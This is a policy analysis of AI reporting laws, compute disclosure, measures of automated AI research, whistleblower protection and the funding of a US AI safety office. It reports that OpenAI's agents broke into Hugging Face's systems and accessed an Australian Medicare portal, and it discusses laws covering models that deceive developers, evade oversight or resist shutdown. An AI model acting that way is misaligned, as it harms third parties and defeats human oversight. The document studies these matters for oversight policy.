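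Incident counts are easy to misread. A company that monitors all its AI agents will find more misbehaviour than one that monitors a tenth of them, so it will look worse. Each report should therefore state how much activity the company monitored and how long the problem lasted before anyone noticed. A company could also misreport an incident as a routine fault, or not report it at all. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in by its models.

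The frameworks should be public. If attackers could use the details of an incident, the company should give them to the government first and publish an account once it has fixed the weakness.

### Documents that specify model behaviour

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, which set out the values and rules that each company trains its models to follow. Officials can test whether a model behaves as its document describes and compare versions to see what the company changed, though they cannot score the document itself.

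A company could publish one document and train its internal models on another, perhaps with private instructions to favour its own interests. This would matter most for models that do AI research, because they help shape their successors. IFP wants Congress to require publication, and there is little reason to keep these documents secret. Anyone who uses a released model can help check it against a public document, but only inspectors with access could check internal models.

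### What a figure for training compute leaves out

Compute looks like the most objective thing to report. For the main stage of training, the usual estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the small pieces, often parts of words, into which developers split text. Only active parameters count, because many models use only some of their weights for each token. Processing a token takes 2 FLOP per active weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6.

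Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters on 5 × 10^13 tokens. The run takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold in the 2023 executive order. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 50,000 chips do 2 × 10^19 a second, so the run lasts 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

An official who knows only the number of chips and the dates can check the company's answer. If each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, and companies usually achieve 30% to 50% of that, then 50,000 chips running for 87 days did between 1.1 × 10^26 and 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company reported half the true figure, its answer would fall outside this range.

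But the formula describes only one stage of the work. Continuing with the same imaginary company:

- **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts problems, and the developer adjusts its weights towards the attempts that worked. Producing an attempt costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from it costs another 6. With 2 × 10^13 tokens of attempts, this adds 8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than half as much again.
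- **Experiments.** A hundred trial runs of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each would use more compute than the main run, though each is far below the threshold.
- **Running the model.** If customers and staff put 10^13 tokens a day through it, at 2 FLOP per active parameter, the company uses 10^25 FLOP a day. After 15 days it has spent as much on running the model as on the main training run.

IFP asks for compute broken down by use: initial training, reinforcement learning, other later training, research that is not training, and service to customers. Automated research takes place largely under the last two headings. Without this breakdown, two companies could report identical training runs while one rents its remaining chips to customers and the other uses them to run thousands of automated researchers.

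An episode at OpenAI shows why the breakdown matters. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical abilities in cyberattack. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in the following week, the allocation of reinforcement learning chips to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. An official watching only the total would hardly have noticed the restriction, and an official who had ordered it to slow research down would have found that it had little effect.

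### How well the companies measure themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. Anthropic put the share that Claude "leads" at 26%, compared with under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The rise deserves attention, but "leads" needs a definition that outsiders can apply, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

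Anthropic had also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output must have risen by less. Thomas Kwa of METR tried several economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. But Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and concise as the old, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

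Naam points out that OpenAI publishes more detail. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents completed 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models.

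This variation makes the overall success rate hard to interpret. If researchers gave agents one monitoring job for every four of these coding jobs, the agents would succeed 36% of the time. If researchers split the work equally between the two kinds, the rate would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that changes in what staff delegate may have affected its results. A government could rule this out by asking for success rates on a fixed mix of tasks.

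Staff surveys are a poor check. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees using its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR considered this very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. Respondents to METR's own survey in May thought AI had doubled the value of their work (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

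The best test of this activity is whether models improve faster. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and several organisations have used versions of it. The METR figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the rest come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT.

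| Measured by | Models | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic's, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 |
| METR | All developers' | 1.4 times the earlier rate |
| OpenAI | Frontier models, on its internal version of the index | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Frontier models | 14 points a year since late 2024 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Zvi notes that the estimate for Anthropic was about 1.7 before METR added the latest unreleased models. METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

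The choice of period matters too. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher than Epoch AI's, but the two periods overlap, so the gap doesn't measure how much progress has sped up. METR's figure for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method it used. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so even a correct reading might overstate progress on tasks that are harder to check.

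*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, which METR saw, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close Anthropic thought it was to doubling its research speed.

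Companies therefore seem to report real trends, but they choose the definitions and leave out much of the uncertainty. Anthropic, for example, wrote the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, chose how to measure it and takes the measurement. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded, in a comment quoted by Zvi, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish later promised a further analysis from Anthropic in November that would cover where the company stood against the policy.

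### Gaming the measures

Whittlestone and Clark warned that companies will be able to "mark their own work" if governments let industry set the standards for assessing AI. They also wanted governments to publish rankings, so that companies would compete to build fairer systems. But a company competing on a score has a reason to raise it by any means, including ones that do nothing for fairness. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

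A company can have reason to overstate or understate how much of its research is automated. If it is about to sell shares, as Anthropic is, it may want to show how much its AI can do. The same company would prefer to report a low figure if a high one would bring restrictions. Officials therefore cannot correct for errors by assuming that they are always in the same direction.

Governments can make their measures harder to game by fixing definitions before anyone knows the results, keeping some tests secret and asking for the underlying logs. They can also compare figures that are difficult to falsify together. For example, if a company reports little automated research but spends heavily on running agents internally, inspectors can ask what those agents are doing.

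### What to publish and what to keep confidential

The main objection to disclosure is that it helps rivals. IFP replies that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general science, so publishing it would do little to change their relative positions. It accepts that figures on a company's own automation are commercially sensitive, but thinks the public interest in them outweighs this. It adds that breakthroughs foreign companies lack may be less suitable for publication.

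This is a good reply for scaling laws but a weaker one for the causes of a company's recent progress, because the evidence officials most need may also be what the company's rivals most want, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest.

IFP would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management, incidents and behaviour specifications, and would not require companies to publish technical figures on capabilities and automation. OpenAI goes further and says the law should make companies track and publicly report their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Under IFP's approach, much of the evidence on automated research would depend on the voluntary releases that CSET found inadequate.

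Disclosing some information publicly and some only to the government would answer most of the objection. Companies could publish their definitions, methods and main results, including the scores of unreleased models. They could confidentially give a government office the compute breakdown, the logs and the causes of any acceleration. The drawback is that outside researchers could not find the office's mistakes, and a government that wanted to avoid alarm could withhold bad news.

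METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains a partial remedy. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A government office could attach a similar table to each of its assessments, so Congress would know what to ask for in a closed session.

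## Requiring companies to report

METR could study Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided how much of the result the public would see. A reporting law takes away part of that choice. Its drafters must decide which companies it covers, what they report, to whom and how soon, and what happens to a company that fails to report or lies. These details matter because a law can exist without covering a serious incident. California already had a reporting law when OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, but it probably did not require OpenAI to tell anyone.

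### Which companies have to report

Most laws identify frontier developers by compute, revenue or both. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much compute a model will take, so a duty based on compute can begin before the model exists. Drafters must specify which compute counts. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the main training run. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the state's threshold of 10^26, although neither stage would reach it alone.

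A compute threshold can miss a smaller model trained on a larger model's outputs, and it can cover a start-up that rents many chips only once. A revenue threshold exempts the start-up, but it also exempts a rich laboratory that sells nothing. Anthropic suggested a way around this in its June 2026 framework, on which it has since based a draft bill for Congress. The framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research spending exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

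The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, shows how a revenue test can go wrong. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Because a model earns nothing before customers use it, the bill would miss every company's newest models, which are the most likely to surprise people.

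A law can also define coverage by what a model can do. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would designate the models whose abilities pose significant risks to national security or public safety. This definition targets the danger directly and would not go out of date as training became more efficient. A compute threshold is cruder but can work from the first day, whereas officials using a capability test would have to agree on the thresholds and know enough about each model to apply them. A company also cannot easily tell whether a model it has not yet trained will be covered under a capability test.

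### What to report, to whom and how fast

Companies use regular reports to describe how they assess their models and what they found, and incident reports to notify officials after something has gone wrong. A government that receives only incident reports will not learn that a company has doubled the speed of its automated research if no accident occurs.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to release them under public-records law.

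A company that reports an incident within three days will get some facts wrong, but waiting a month may leave others exposed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that New York sets a single deadline of 72 hours, while California and the EU vary the deadline with the severity of the incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act, described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, offers a sensible compromise in which companies would file a first report within seven days and add to it as they learned more. If a model could improve itself autonomously or seriously endanger the public, the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours.

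These deadlines normally run from the day a company discovers the problem, so a company that monitors its models badly can comply and still report long after the problem began.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $50 million in delays and lost sales. If the company cared only about money, it would stay silent whenever

chance of being caught × fine < $50 million

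Suppose reporting would cost a company $50 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a company that committed a single violation by not reporting would save money even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. That company could expect to save money by not reporting only if its chance of being caught were below one in twelve.

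Small fines still have some effect because companies also fear lawsuits and embarrassment. But a government that cannot raise the fine should try to raise the chance of catching violators, so a reporting law should protect whistleblowers.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US law of this kind. New York's governor negotiated amendments to the state's RAISE Act, and the final version closely follows SB 53. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them.

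| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same compute and revenue thresholds | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP |
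| Regular reports | Public safety framework; public report on each new model; summaries to the state of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Public safety framework, which must cover internal use | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold; under the Code, a safety framework and a report on each model |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
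| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents | No protection of its own | EU whistleblower directive |

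The EU has the lowest compute threshold and by far the largest fines, under Article 101 of the Act. Article 91 also lets the European Commission formally request documents and information from a company by a deadline, and an incomplete or misleading answer can bring the same fine as a breach of the Act's other duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask, for example, how a company divides its compute between training and internal research, provided it needs the answer to check compliance. Neither state law gives this power to the office that receives the reports, so California's emergency office has to work with what companies send it.

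The weakness of the EU's AI Act is that its duties apply to models that companies put on the European market. The Act's preamble excludes some models that a company uses only for its own internal processes. A company could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model doing AI research, and nobody has yet tested that argument in court.

Among other states, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

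### What the US government can demand without a new law

The federal government had a reporting rule for about fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their size and location. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

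The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Congress did not repeal it when Trump revoked the order, so a president could use it again. Section 705 lets the government demand reports and records, inspect premises, and take testimony under oath. BIS already uses it for compulsory surveys of defence-related industries. A survey of frontier AI could plausibly cover:

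- how many AI chips each company owns or rents, and where they are
- which large training runs it plans
- how it protects model weights
- the results of tests it has already run.

Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial to a frontier company, but the threat of prison may deter its executives from refusing.

Section 705 lets the government collect only the information it needs to carry out the Act, which concerns the industrial base for national defence. A count of chips fits that purpose well, but a standing duty to report every dangerous thing a model does fits less well, and a company might challenge it. The section does not protect whistleblowers, and the government must normally keep what it collects confidential. Most of the Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

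The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can similarly order companies to answer detailed questions without first suspecting them of an offence, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. It has used this power on AI companies. Its questions must concern business practices, so they would suit claims about safety better than the details of a training run.

These powers are enough to start with, but their use depends on who is president. A president can end a survey as easily as Trump revoked the 2023 executive order.

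### The bills before Congress

None of the federal bills is law. The one closest to the state laws is the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. IFP picks out three duties that would reach models a company uses only internally:

- The company's public safety framework must explain how it reviews risk assessments before using a model internally.
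- It must periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use.
- It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved.

Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would send their reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

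The July version had two serious faults. It left out whistleblower protection, and it would have overridden the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology about a similar proposal from OpenAI, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) explains the danger of overriding state laws. Congress can cancel them at once, but the federal replacement needs definitions, tests and staff that do not exist, so for some years the country could have less reporting than before.

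Trahan then rewrote the bill. The new version would override only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting, and make companies disclose progress towards recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan published a summary of the revision on 19 November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte had still not put his name to it in early December. The revision, though better, therefore has less Republican support than the earlier version.

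The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, is narrower. Companies would have to report when a model tries to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, when somebody steals its weights, and when it shows that it can speed up AI development by itself. IFP notes that the bill covers models a company never releases. Of all these proposals, it comes closest to providing a warning that AI research is being automated.

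The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and leave states free to go further. It would also place government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit automated research. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its provisions would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in March 2027, companies would begin to comply in September 2028.

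The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse then. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but they will still face a president who opposes binding rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress might win enough votes to override a veto. The narrow bills may therefore have better prospects than the comprehensive ones.

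### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026), and told the public the next day.

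IFP's claim that neither state law would have required this disclosure turns on how each law defines an incident. New York's was not yet in force, so for that law the question is hypothetical. California's law defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways, and one can check them in turn:

1. **Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.** Nobody died or was hurt.
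2. **A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.** The law reserves "catastrophic" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Nobody has reported harm on that scale.
3. **The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.** OpenAI lost control, but again nobody was hurt.
4. **A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.** The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

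Only the fourth definition is open to argument. OpenAI said the incident happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation". A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI designed the test to elicit attacks on a practice target, not to elicit deception of OpenAI itself. The prosecutor would still have to show that the agents had deceived the company and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

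IFP is therefore probably right about California, though it would be more accurate to say that the law "would not clearly have required" a report. New York's final text uses almost the same definition as California's, so the same conclusion applies there. The bill New York's legislature first passed in 2025 was broader. It counted a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, as an incident if it gave evidence of increased risk. Under that wording, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it had nothing to report.

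Some federal proposals would not have covered the attack either. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement, but according to Broadband Breakfast, its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Seven weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had proposed a federal duty to report incidents "involving deployed models", but the attack involved a model it had not released. The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably have covered the attack, because it includes unreleased models that try to evade human oversight.

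No deadline would have made OpenAI's announcement much faster, since it came within a day of the company identifying its agents. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. The law matters more when the victim hasn't noticed the attack.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agents gained access.

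OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn of the access, depending on which day in August it found out, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A 72-hour reporting rule would have removed most of the delay in telling the government. The seven-day deadline in the AI Incident Reporting Act would have shortened it by 3 to 33 days. California's 15-day deadline would have helped only if OpenAI learned of the access before 26 August, and only if the access counted as an incident under California's definition, which is doubtful for the reasons given above.

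None of these deadlines would have shortened the first part, which was longer than the second whichever August date is used. To shorten it, a law would have to require companies to keep records of what their agents do outside the company and to review those records promptly. The reports would also have gone to the wrong place, because filing with California's emergency office does not notify the Australian government.

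A simpler trigger would cover both incidents. A company should have to report whenever one of its models enters someone else's computer system without permission, even if it happened in a test or no one was hurt. It should tell the system's owner as well as its own government. This would produce some reports of trivial events, but the paperwork would be a burden only for a company whose models did this often, and the intrusions would then be a bigger problem than the paperwork.

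### Whistleblowers as a check on false reports

Officials usually have nothing to compare a company's report with. The employees who produced the original figures are the most likely to notice if one has been falsified, but they risk their jobs if they report it.

Legal protection for employees who speak out does little if their employer can make them sign it away. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they did not sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

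California forbids large developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, and requires these companies to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who runs training jobs and sees a false compute figure would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it is unclear whether a misleading figure for automated research counts as one, and employees should not have to settle that question before calling a regulator.

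At the federal level, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, had a section protecting employees from retaliation. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the draft's "best-thought-out provision", because it covered the whole industry and employees could not waive their rights. The July version of the FRONTIER Act dropped the section but still invited confidential reports from any "member of the public". An employee could have used this channel, but the bill would not have stopped the company from firing them for it.

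The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill the gap. It would protect staff who report security weaknesses, violations of law, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and no employment contract could remove these rights. The bill requires no new agency and no agreement on how to measure recursive self-improvement, so Congress could pass it while still debating other measures.

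Whistleblowers cannot replace inspections. A company may restrict sensitive results to a few loyal people, and as AI takes over more of the research, fewer employees will see what is happening. Whistleblower protection works best when the law sets clear duties, because an employee can then point to a specific false statement.

### Cost, secrecy and paper compliance

Some objections to reporting laws are about cost. If a company just above California's revenue threshold employed ten people full time on reporting, at $500,000 each with overheads, it would spend $5 million, or 1% of its revenue. That is noticeable but bearable, and the leading companies earn many times more. They also already write safety frameworks and model reports. Fatima Khan thinks Congress could set up public reporting more quickly than any other part of OpenAI's proposal, because those documents could serve as templates.

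She is more concerned about start-ups, since audits and evaluations could impose costs on a young company just as it reaches the frontier. The burden depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. The cost of reporting similar facts in different formats under different laws is easier to avoid, because governments could accept one common form without agreeing on every duty.

Lawmakers usually address the objection about trade secrets by letting companies redact what they publish. Khan observes that OpenAI's proposed grounds for redaction (security, trade secrets and proprietary information) could cover almost anything. The annual audit in OpenAI's proposal would check whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether its redactions are justified. Khan recommends that companies file a full version confidentially and that someone outside the company settle disputes over what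 to withhold. The office holding those files would become a target for spies, so it needs good security before it asks for the most sensitive ones.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies may comply only on paper. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then requires the developer to follow it. A company therefore runs more risk of breaking the law if it sets itself strict tests than if it promises little. Over time, lawyers may take over the drafting, and the frameworks may get vaguer.

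Precise federal definitions would help, but they can take years to settle. Khan gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Congress could avoid some of this delay by writing a few plain triggers into the law itself, such as theft of model weights or unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, and leaving the difficult measurements to officials.

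Even a vague framework contains commitments that prosecutors and employees can hold a company to. A regulator that can ask follow-up questions, as the European Commission can, does not have to accept a vague answer. But someone with enough expertise to notice what is missing has to read the reports.

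## Building an office that can use the information

In the United States, reading the companies' reports would mainly be CAISI's job. To do it well, the centre needs money, skilled staff, a firm legal basis and influence over decision-makers. UK AISI has far more money, staff and influence, but its legal basis is no firmer.

### Money

Press reports differ on CAISI's annual budget because one includes a temporary loan. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives the centre's regular allocation, $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) gives about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies upgrade their technology. The loan will run out, and the centre will presumably have to repay it, so $10 million is the better estimate of the annual funding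 it can rely on.

The two articles roughly agree on the size of the British budget, although they compare it with different figures for CAISI's. The Associated Press puts it at about eight times $10 million, or about $80 million, and Transformer at almost six times $15 million, or almost $90 million.

Several American proposals would bring CAISI close to that level. IFP proposes $84 million a year for 184 staff, or about $457,000 per position. The last column of the table applies that rate to the other figures.

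| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | Posts at $457,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Present appropriation | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus loan | 33 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | 44 |
| $50–100 million | America First Policy Institute | 109–219 |
| $84 million | IFP | 184 |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | 219 |

Former Trump officials founded the America First Policy Institute, so the president's opponents are not the only ones who want a bigger centre. The shortage did not start with him, either. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), President Biden's March 2024 budget request proposed $50 million for the centre's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The centre's present appropriation is a fifth of that.

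Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee wanted more than the $20 million in the House bill, but were limited by a rule that prevents bills already introduced from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Even the draft act would only authorise Congress to spend its $100 million, and the centre could not hire anyone with that money until Congress passed a separate appropriation.

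The cost of $457,000 a post looks high for a government office because much of it would go on things other than pay. If an employee costs $250,000 on average, including pension and health insurance, 184 employees cost $46 million. That leaves $38 million for computing, outside contractors, and secure rooms and networks for the companies' secrets. If an advanced chip rents for $3 an hour, $10 million would rent about 380 of them for a year. That is enough for a great deal of testing but not nearly enough to train a frontier model, which CAISSI does not need to do.

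Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis's original costing for IFP (2026) allows $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running the tests, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing in frontier expertise. Computing, contracts and other staff raise the total from $52 million to "up to" $84 million. IFP now calls $84 million a minimum, because managing a response to automated research would take much more. IFP may be right, but the costing supports that figure only for the centre's more ordinary work.

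### Staff

METR spent eleven weeks studying one question at one company. If a government team of five could complete four such studies a year, the office would need three teams, or fifteen people, to study six companies twice a year. It would need more staff to test new models, examine Chinese ones and answer letters from Congress. CAISI's current appropriation pays for 22 people at IFP's rate.

UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. In July, CAISI was still known for having some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano. He has since left, and the Associated Press mentions other departures. In an office this small, a few resignations can remove most of its expertise on a subject.

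Replacing them is difficult. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out a little below $200,000, and Marsh notes that even under special hiring rules the government pays less than AI specialists can earn at non-profits, let alone companies. He also thinks narrow jobs under managers who do not understand the technology would deter specialists. In his view, hiring only people who share the administration's exact views on AI would probably lead to poor judgement. He would put the best recruits in small teams that work across departments.

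The government already has several ways to hire faster. It can appoint experts and consultants directly. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, it can borrow people from universities and some non-profits, usually for two years at a time. The Defense Production Act also provides for an executive reserve of people outside government who train in advance to take up posts in an emergency. Marsh suggests using this reserve for AI. It would suit a crisis in which the centre needed fifty more engineers within a week.

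Secondments get the most staff from a small budget. If a non-profit pays a researcher $300,000 a year and agrees to keep paying 60% of that during a secondment, CAISSI pays only the remaining $120,000. But secondees leave just as they have learned how the government works, and they may hesitate to offend the organisation that still pays most of their salary.

### Standing in law

The centre's tasks, listed on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary testing agreements with companies, leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, assessing foreign models for hidden weaknesses, and coordinating the methods that other agencies use. But Congress has never written these responsibilities into law. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements that cover testing before and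 after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Without a law behind it, the centre changed a good deal in 2026, and Congress did not vote on any of it:

- In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher.
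- In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no reason.
- In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.
- In July Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, as Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported.
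- On 29 September the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", and the centre changed its name to match.

The new name changes little. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order alters no statute and places no duties on companies. The end of publication matters more, though it was less complete than some accounts suggest. The centre's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so at least one assessment appeared after mid-June. NIST has also issued, under the new name, the centre's guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing. But in August members of Congress were asking why the reports on models had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research.

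UK AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI, so its advantage must come from something else. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers, and ministers renamed it in February 2025 without a vote in Parliament.

### Influence, and the restriction of Mythos and Fable

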